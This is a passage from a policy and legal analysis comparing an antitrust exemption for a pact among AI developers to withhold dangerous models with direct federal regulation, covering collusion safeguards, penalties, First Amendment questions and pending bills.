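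| Separated staff | Participants have no role in pricing, sales or launch planning, during the talks or for a year afterward | A participant's notes turn up in a pricing meeting |
| Independent tester | No company can choose, pay or dismiss the tester on its own, and none sees a rival's results early | A company changes its plans just before a rival's failed test becomes public |
| Government chair and transcripts | An official can stop any discussion, and a full record exists | The official never intervenes, or the companies arrive with everything settled |
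| Published notices | The public can read the agreement and learn of each delay on the day it begins | Every notice gives the same vague reason |
| Entry for outsiders | Any developer can join on equal terms, or use the test without joining | Outsiders wait longer for a test than members do |
| End date | Protection expires unless an agency reviews the risk and the effect on customers | The agency renews it without looking at prices |
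| Loss of protection on breach | Companies owe treble damages for conduct outside the agreement | Officials keep finding breaches that no company reported |

The July bill includes only some items on this list, such as controls on how companies use information. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already requires the official chair and the transcripts.

An official who attends the meetings can prevent collusion only while they are in session. According to the Justice Department, makers of optical disc drives discussed prices during their trade organization's meetings, and in 2011 Hitachi agreed to pay $21.1 million in fines. But if C and D wanted to fix prices under the exemption, they would do it where no official was present, such as over dinner. Inspectors should therefore be able to request participants' messages from the days around a meeting, as well as the transcript.

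Companies planning a merger already separate staff in a similar way. They may give sensitive data to a "clean team," often made up of outside advisers, which passes on only summaries. A developer could do the same with its rivals' test data. Its chief executive needs to know if the company's own model fails, but doesn't need to hear about a rival's failure before the public does. A company with few experts on biological weapons would find it harder to keep them out of launch planning for a year, because they are the people who know whether its next model is safe.

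### When one safeguard weakens another

C learns from a published notice that A's model will be late, which is the kind of information that limits on data are supposed to protect. The notice is still worth publishing because customers need it to plan, and outsiders who might fill the gap learn about the delay when C does.

The companies have much less reason to share test dates in advance. They need to know that nobody is releasing models that failed, and the tester can confirm that on the day a model goes on sale. If D's model passes, A, B and C don't need to know when D submitted it. The four could then enforce the pact without the early warning that would help them enforce a cartel.

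Admitting outsiders makes collusion harder in the repeated game. With eight equal companies and detection after one period, *d* has to be at least 0.875 instead of 0.75. But every new member hears what the others say in meetings and is no longer independent. A developer such as E should be able to use the test and advertise that it passed without attending the meetings or promising to delay anything.

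A company outside a safety pact should also get the pact's results as quickly as a member would. Singh makes a related point in ProMarket about Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos. Google could use the model to secure its browser while smaller rivals waited, and CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company, had access that smaller ones didn't. Members of a safety pact could gain a similar advantage if they saw new safeguards months before everyone else.

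The hardest safeguard to design is the penalty for a breach. If one improper conversation between C and D ended protection for the whole pact, all four companies could owe treble damages for every delay, even though A and B did nothing wrong. Few companies would sign on those terms. But if C and D lost protection only for that conversation, they might decide it was worth the risk.

As a compromise, only the companies that took part in a breach would lose protection, both for the conversation and for any delay it affected. The first company to report a breach would keep the rest of its protection. Existing leniency rules offer a model, since a company that confesses first and cooperates with its victims can also avoid treble damages. Sovinsky's results suggest that such a reward can change behavior. In the repeated game, the reward would give each company another reason to betray a cartel.

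The agency should monitor the market as well as the companies' conduct in meetings. Signs of collusion could include smaller discounts for large customers, evenly spaced launches or prices that stay high while costs fall. The agency could also use Duso and colleagues' method and check whether the four are losing customers to outsiders, as they probably would if they had started to collude. A chip shortage could raise everyone's prices too, so the agency would have to compare the four with developers outside the pact before accusing anyone.

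### Holding the talks without an exemption

Congress could avoid part of this problem by granting no exemption and leaving the companies to talk under ordinary antitrust law. Hanley and Rao want safety talks to proceed under a structure of their own, as an interim arrangement "until real leadership arrives in Washington."

Under ordinary law, researchers could still work together on tests and standards as long as each company decided alone what to release. Most of the checklist would still be useful, because a lawyer defending the talks would want an agenda, a record and an outside tester even if no statute required them. The companies would also be more careful if they knew customers could sue over anything they said.

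The drawback of talks without an exemption is that they can't produce a binding promise to withhold a model. If publicity and separate decisions are enough to prevent a dangerous release, such talks are still the better choice, because they put less competition at risk. If the companies can't stop unless they can rely on each other to stop too, the talks will produce better tests but the race will continue.

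### Safeguards so heavy that nobody uses them

Lawmakers who worry only about collusion could write an exemption that no company would use. Felstead notes in Lawfare that antitrust risk already deters cautious companies. A long list of conditions could also deter them, because each one gives their lawyers another potential problem to worry about.

The history of the Defense Production Act is at least consistent with this. Companies entered into 30 voluntary agreements in the Act's first year, when they had complete immunity. By early 2020, under the tighter rules, only two agreements were in force, both for civilian ships that the military might need in a war. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the rules, because in 1950 the country was mobilizing for the Korean War and had many more reasons to make agreements.

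Heavy rules can also push conversations into private channels. Suppose a researcher at B finds a way around the safeguards of every leading model. Waiting a week for a meeting with an official chair would be absurd, so the researcher may send a private message to a friend at C instead. The warning gets through, but there is no record of it, and the two may go on to discuss when their next models are due.

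The safeguards should therefore depend on how much the conduct could harm customers:

- A researcher who warns a rival about a flaw should only have to log the message, perhaps within two days.
- Companies designing a test together should need an agenda, a lawyer in the room and limits on data.
- Companies agreeing to delay a model should have to meet every condition on the checklist.

Congress could put the basic protections for customers in the statute and leave details such as the two-day deadline to rules that an agency can amend as the technology changes.

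An exemption that produces no complaints or breaches may be unused rather than successful. The agency should suspect underuse if tests keep finding dangerous models but nobody files a notice, or if only companies with large legal departments take part. It could also ask safety researchers each year, in confidence, which warnings they wanted to send to another company but didn't, and why.

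## Choosing between an exempted agreement and direct regulation

The customers of A, B, C and D need protection from collusion mainly because four rivals would be deciding together what to sell. Congress could make that decision instead. If a federal rule barred every developer from releasing a model that failed a test for biological risk, each company would have to comply regardless of what the others did, and customers would have no agreement to challenge. The Supreme Court's rent control decision, *Fisher v. Berkeley*, supports this conclusion.

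This protection covers only what the rule requires. A statute that sets both the threshold and the length of the delay leaves the companies nothing to negotiate. If a statute requires only "reasonable safeguards" and the four companies meet privately to settle how little would satisfy it, customers could sue over that meeting. They could also sue if the law required a delay of six months and the companies agreed on eight.

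### The pact and a federal rule on the same facts

Suppose Congress is choosing between two statutes. The first exempts the four developers' pact from antitrust law. The second makes the pact's main promise binding on all frontier developers and has an agency enforce it.

The exemption does nothing about developer E, which refused to sign. Each time a member withholds a model, some of its customers go to E, so E profits from staying out and the members have a growing reason to quit. The rule binds E too if E is large enough to be covered. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. A small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model would not be covered.

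A and B might prefer the pact because it required their consent, which let them insist on the six-month limit. Congress could drop the limit without asking them.

Neither statute deals well with foreign developers. An American rule can cover a foreign company that sells in the United States, but it's hard to enforce against one that has no American assets and posts its weights on a foreign website. A contract can bind a foreign company everywhere, but only if the company agrees to join.

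The exemption for the pact needs an act of Congress, just as the rule does. Once exempted, the four could start within weeks and revise the threshold quickly, though any of them could veto a stricter one. An agency usually has to propose a change, take comments and defend the result in court, which can take more than a year, but it doesn't need D's consent.

Governments can act much faster when they already have the power to regulate, and probably faster than competitors could negotiate an agreement. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes this as the first direct use of American export controls on model weights. *AI #173*, by the blogger thezvi, called the outcome a White House pause in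 AI deployment.

The companies know more than any agency about what their models can do. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that Congress will ask how recent changes in staff and leadership have affected the Commerce Department's AI testing center. An agency could get expertise by licensing private testers, but it would still need people who could tell when a tester was wrong.

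Compliance is easier to verify under direct regulation, because an agency can demand evidence. Under an exempted agreement, the tester can see only what the contract allows, and a participating company might start disputing the contract when a test goes badly.

The pact's penalties are weak, which its members may not expect. American courts enforce agreed damages only if they are a reasonable estimate of the loss, not a punishment. If D broke the pact, the other three could probably claim for sales they lost to D, but not for the added risk of an epidemic. They could also ask a judge to order D to stop selling. Such an order against A or B would come too late, because their customers would already have copies of the weights.

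A regulator can punish violations, but lawmakers have to set fines high enough to outweigh the profit from breaking the rules. Suppose D earns $100 million a month by releasing a failed model six months early, and the fine is $1 million a day. D would earn $600 million and pay about $182 million in fines, keeping about $418 million. Anthropic's framework would avoid this by tying fines to a company's worldwide revenue and raising them for repeated violations.

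A rule also ends the companies' exposure to treble damages for the delay, which came to $360 million in the earlier example. It should also help them against claims from customers who were promised a delivery date, since courts often excuse a seller when a new government rule prevents delivery. The companies would still face other lawsuits. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley was planning a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. The developers could also sue the agency, and a judge might suspend the rule during the case.

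Direct regulation is not always more open to the public than an exempted agreement. The executive order that President Trump signed in June asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He noted in mid-October that the administration still had not published its framework or made clear which models it covers. A hospital waiting for A's model could learn more from a published pact than from an unpublished federal framework. The advantage of a proper rule is that an agency has to give reasons for its decisions and a court can review them.

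### Could Congress forbid A and B to publish their weights?

A private promise not to publish raises little difficulty under the First Amendment, which limits the government. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a source sue newspapers that had broken a promise to keep his name secret, because the newspapers had restricted themselves. If the government instead banned publishing model weights, a developer could argue that the ban suppressed speech.

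The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court applied a more lenient test because the order targeted what the program did.

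Model weights seem closer to the DVD program. They are billions of numbers that nobody can read for their ideas, and the government would object to what a computer can do with them. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied.

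A's best argument would be that the government can't require permission before publication. Courts are especially suspicious of such requirements, and in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. Congress could reduce the risk by applying one test to all dangerous models, published or not, and setting a short deadline for the agency. A blanket ban on open weights would be much harder to defend because it would also cover harmless models.

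### What Amodei asked for in June and in November

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes, which need Federal Aviation Administration approval before they carry passengers. He proposed mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, with safeguards against political favoritism. Either a public agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects could run the tests.

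Amodei conceded much of the case against regulation, including that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions and that the effects of a technology can be hard to foresee until they are hard to control. He said this was why he had supported only transparency laws earlier, when rules written in advance might have missed the real dangers. By June he thought the dangers were clear enough to write binding rules.

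In September, Amodei asked for coordination among the companies and a narrow antitrust waiver. On November 30 he returned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. None concerns antitrust. That is consistent with the rest of the plan, because companies don't need an antitrust waiver to follow a pace set by law. They might still want one until such a law passed.

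The November plan goes well beyond the June one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it would let the government stop an internal training run as well as a release. An agency would set capability thresholds and block models whose safety and security hadn't kept up with their capabilities. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards developers for making models safer. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Federal law would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and obeying it wouldn't protect a company from liability.

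Anthropic also announced steps of its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. These delays count against the claim that no developer can slow down alone. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, so investors didn't punish it either. But six weeks is a short delay, and the companies may have waited only because they expected others to do the same.

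That possibility matters in *Buist*. The subscribers can now point to two slowdowns that hadn't happened when they sued in September. Anthropic gave its own reasons for the delay, including better protection for its weights, so the timing alone doesn't prove an agreement. The plaintiffs' lawyers will still ask what the companies told each other in between.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a different proposal within hours of Amodei's. They want shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would raise these limits only as they proved their safeguards. According to Parekh, Altman and Brockman give the government no role. Competitors that agreed on such limits without a law behind them would need an antitrust exemption far more than companies that followed Amodei's plan.

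### Who should be trusted to set the limit?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls it a mistake to let the AI industry shape its own regulatory system, even if its leaders mean well. Karpf thinks Amodei's fears are sincere but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing.

Karpf's most useful argument concerns outside evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept supervisors, and that banks fear heavy fines. He expects evaluators without such backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron. He also expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers beside them to eventually apply for those engineers' jobs.

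The pact is open to the same objection, because its four members pay the tester and could replace it after an unwelcome result. A regulator's inspectors would have legal authority to gain access and punish violations, which is a large improvement, but the regulator would have trouble keeping good staff because government employees are paid much less than AI engineers.

Others worry that established companies would use the regulator against their rivals. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares a power to block models with drug companies designing an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. In this comparison, publishers of open weights would be the generic drug makers. A and B have good reason to worry about a rule that C and D helped to write, because they couldn't decline it as they could an agreement. An agency could limit the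 danger by letting A and B comment on the test and challenge it in court, but commenting and litigating cost money, and E has less of it than C.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, predicts "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and a handicap against China, which he doesn't expect to adopt the same constraints. Fortune (2026), which quotes him, responds that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. That shows competition can survive regulation, but a restaurant doesn't need approval for each new dish. A fixed deadline for the agency would better address the fear of queues. The concern about China applies equally to the pact, which also delays American models.

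### The bills that would restrict a release

The longest-standing proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department within 90 days of becoming law. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release an advanced system without complying, and publishing its weights would count as a release. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, so a court could impose more than the amount that left D with a profit in the example above.

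The bill would require a developer to take part in the tests but not to pass them. If D's model gave substantial help in making a biological weapon, D would get a formal report describing the risk and could then release the model. The bill does less than the pact on this most important point. It is meant as a first stage, in which the department would gather evidence for seven years and, within 360 days, recommend a permanent system, possibly with licensing.

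Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were drafting a stronger measure. Their bill would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block certain unsafe models, much as the European Commission can under Article 93, and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The senators disagreed about who should run the tests.

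| Proposal | Effect on a release | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 | No release without taking part in federal tests | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025; sponsors asked for a vote in September 2026 |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Government could block unsafe models | Talks stalled by late September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Outside assessments, and emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk | Referred to two House committees in July 2026 |
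| Homeland Security shutdown bill | Department could order dangerous systems shut down | Introduced in July 2026 |

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports the stalled talks, and Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* covers the shutdown bill. None of the four appears to have passed either chamber by early December. On October 1, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, failed to advance when a Republican objected.

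These bills may do better in the next Congress, since Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. WilmerHale counts 55 Democratic senators, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A regulatory bill would therefore need votes from at least five Republicans. It would also need the signature of the president, who in September called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

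An exemption would not clearly be easier to pass than direct regulation. Senators Cruz and Hawley, who rejected an exemption outright at the September hearing, have both worked on direct regulation. Such senators may find it easier to support a bill that orders companies to stop than one that lets them decide together when to stop.

### Arrangements that combine the two

Congress could exempt an agreement temporarily, until a regulation replaces it. Biologists did something similar without a statute. In 1974 a group of prominent scientists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Scientists agreed on interim safeguards at a conference the next year, and the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. Agreeing was easier for the biologists than it would be for AI developers, because the biologists weren't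 selling competing products.

The pact's exemption could end on the day a federal rule on biological risk takes effect. But the four companies might come to like their own arrangement and lobby against the rule. A fixed end date would help, because the companies would lose their protection even if they delayed the rule. Congress should also make sure that a weak rule, such as a duty only to report test results, doesn't end a stronger promise to withhold.

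On September 29, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord states that lawmakers may eventually write these measures into law, but for now Trump describes it as morally binding.

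A president's signature doesn't exempt those meetings from antitrust law, just as official encouragement didn't protect the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*. The accord contains no reported promise to withhold a model, so the antitrust risk is moderate as long as the companies discuss audits and not release dates. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

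The industry could also write standards that bind every company once an agency approves them. American power companies followed voluntary reliability standards for decades. After a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress made the standards enforceable. An industry-backed organization still drafts them, but they take effect only if the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, and the commission can send a draft back. A, B, C and D could draft their biological test this way, and E would have to pass it too.

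The agency must have a real choice between exempting an agreement and regulating directly, and a legal standard for making it. In 1933 Congress let industries write codes of competition that became law when the president approved them. The Supreme Court struck the system down in *Schechter Poultry v. United States* (1935) because Congress had given the president almost no guidance on which codes to approve. An AI statute should specify which risks count and require the agency to consider the effect on competition. The FRONTIER Act, which uses licensed private assessors, is a milder mixture of private and government regulation. The Commerce Department would make the rules for those assessors and for the safety frameworks that developers must publish (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*).

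Congress could also exempt only those restraints that an official has approved one by one. Exporters can already seek such approval under the Export Trading Company Act of 1982 by asking the Commerce Department for a certificate covering particular joint conduct. The department has 90 days to decide and needs the attorney general's agreement. A certificate removes the threat of criminal charges and treble damages, though an injured party may still sue for its actual loss. Ninety days would be far too long to wait after a failed AI test, so the official would have to approve the pact in advance and review each delay after it began. This approach would protect customers much better than the July exemption bill, but E could still release whatever it liked.

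### When each choice is better

Direct regulation is the better choice when lawmakers can define the danger well enough to test for it, when developers outside the agreement could soon build equally dangerous models, and when an agency has the staff and legal power to enforce its decisions. The biological threshold nearly meets the first condition, because the developers already test for it. The second is probably met too, because rivals catch up quickly. The third is doubtful today, so a statute should fund testers and set a deadline for their decisions.

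An exempted agreement is better than direct regulation if only a few companies can build the dangerous models, all of them are willing to sign, and the danger is too new for anyone to write a sound rule. Suppose four such companies discover that their latest models can all evade a safeguard they all relied on. They could agree on a short delay that week, while an agency was still working out what to measure. This works only if Congress has already passed the exemption. The exemption should require an official to review the delay within weeks, since the companies would be judging a danger that nobody else could yet assess.

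If Congress can write a sound rule but an agency needs a year or two to prepare, an exemption with an end date could cover that period. The exemption makes sense only if the companies would use it to withhold something. Existing law already lets them compare test methods, so if that is all they would do, Congress would do better to work on the rule.
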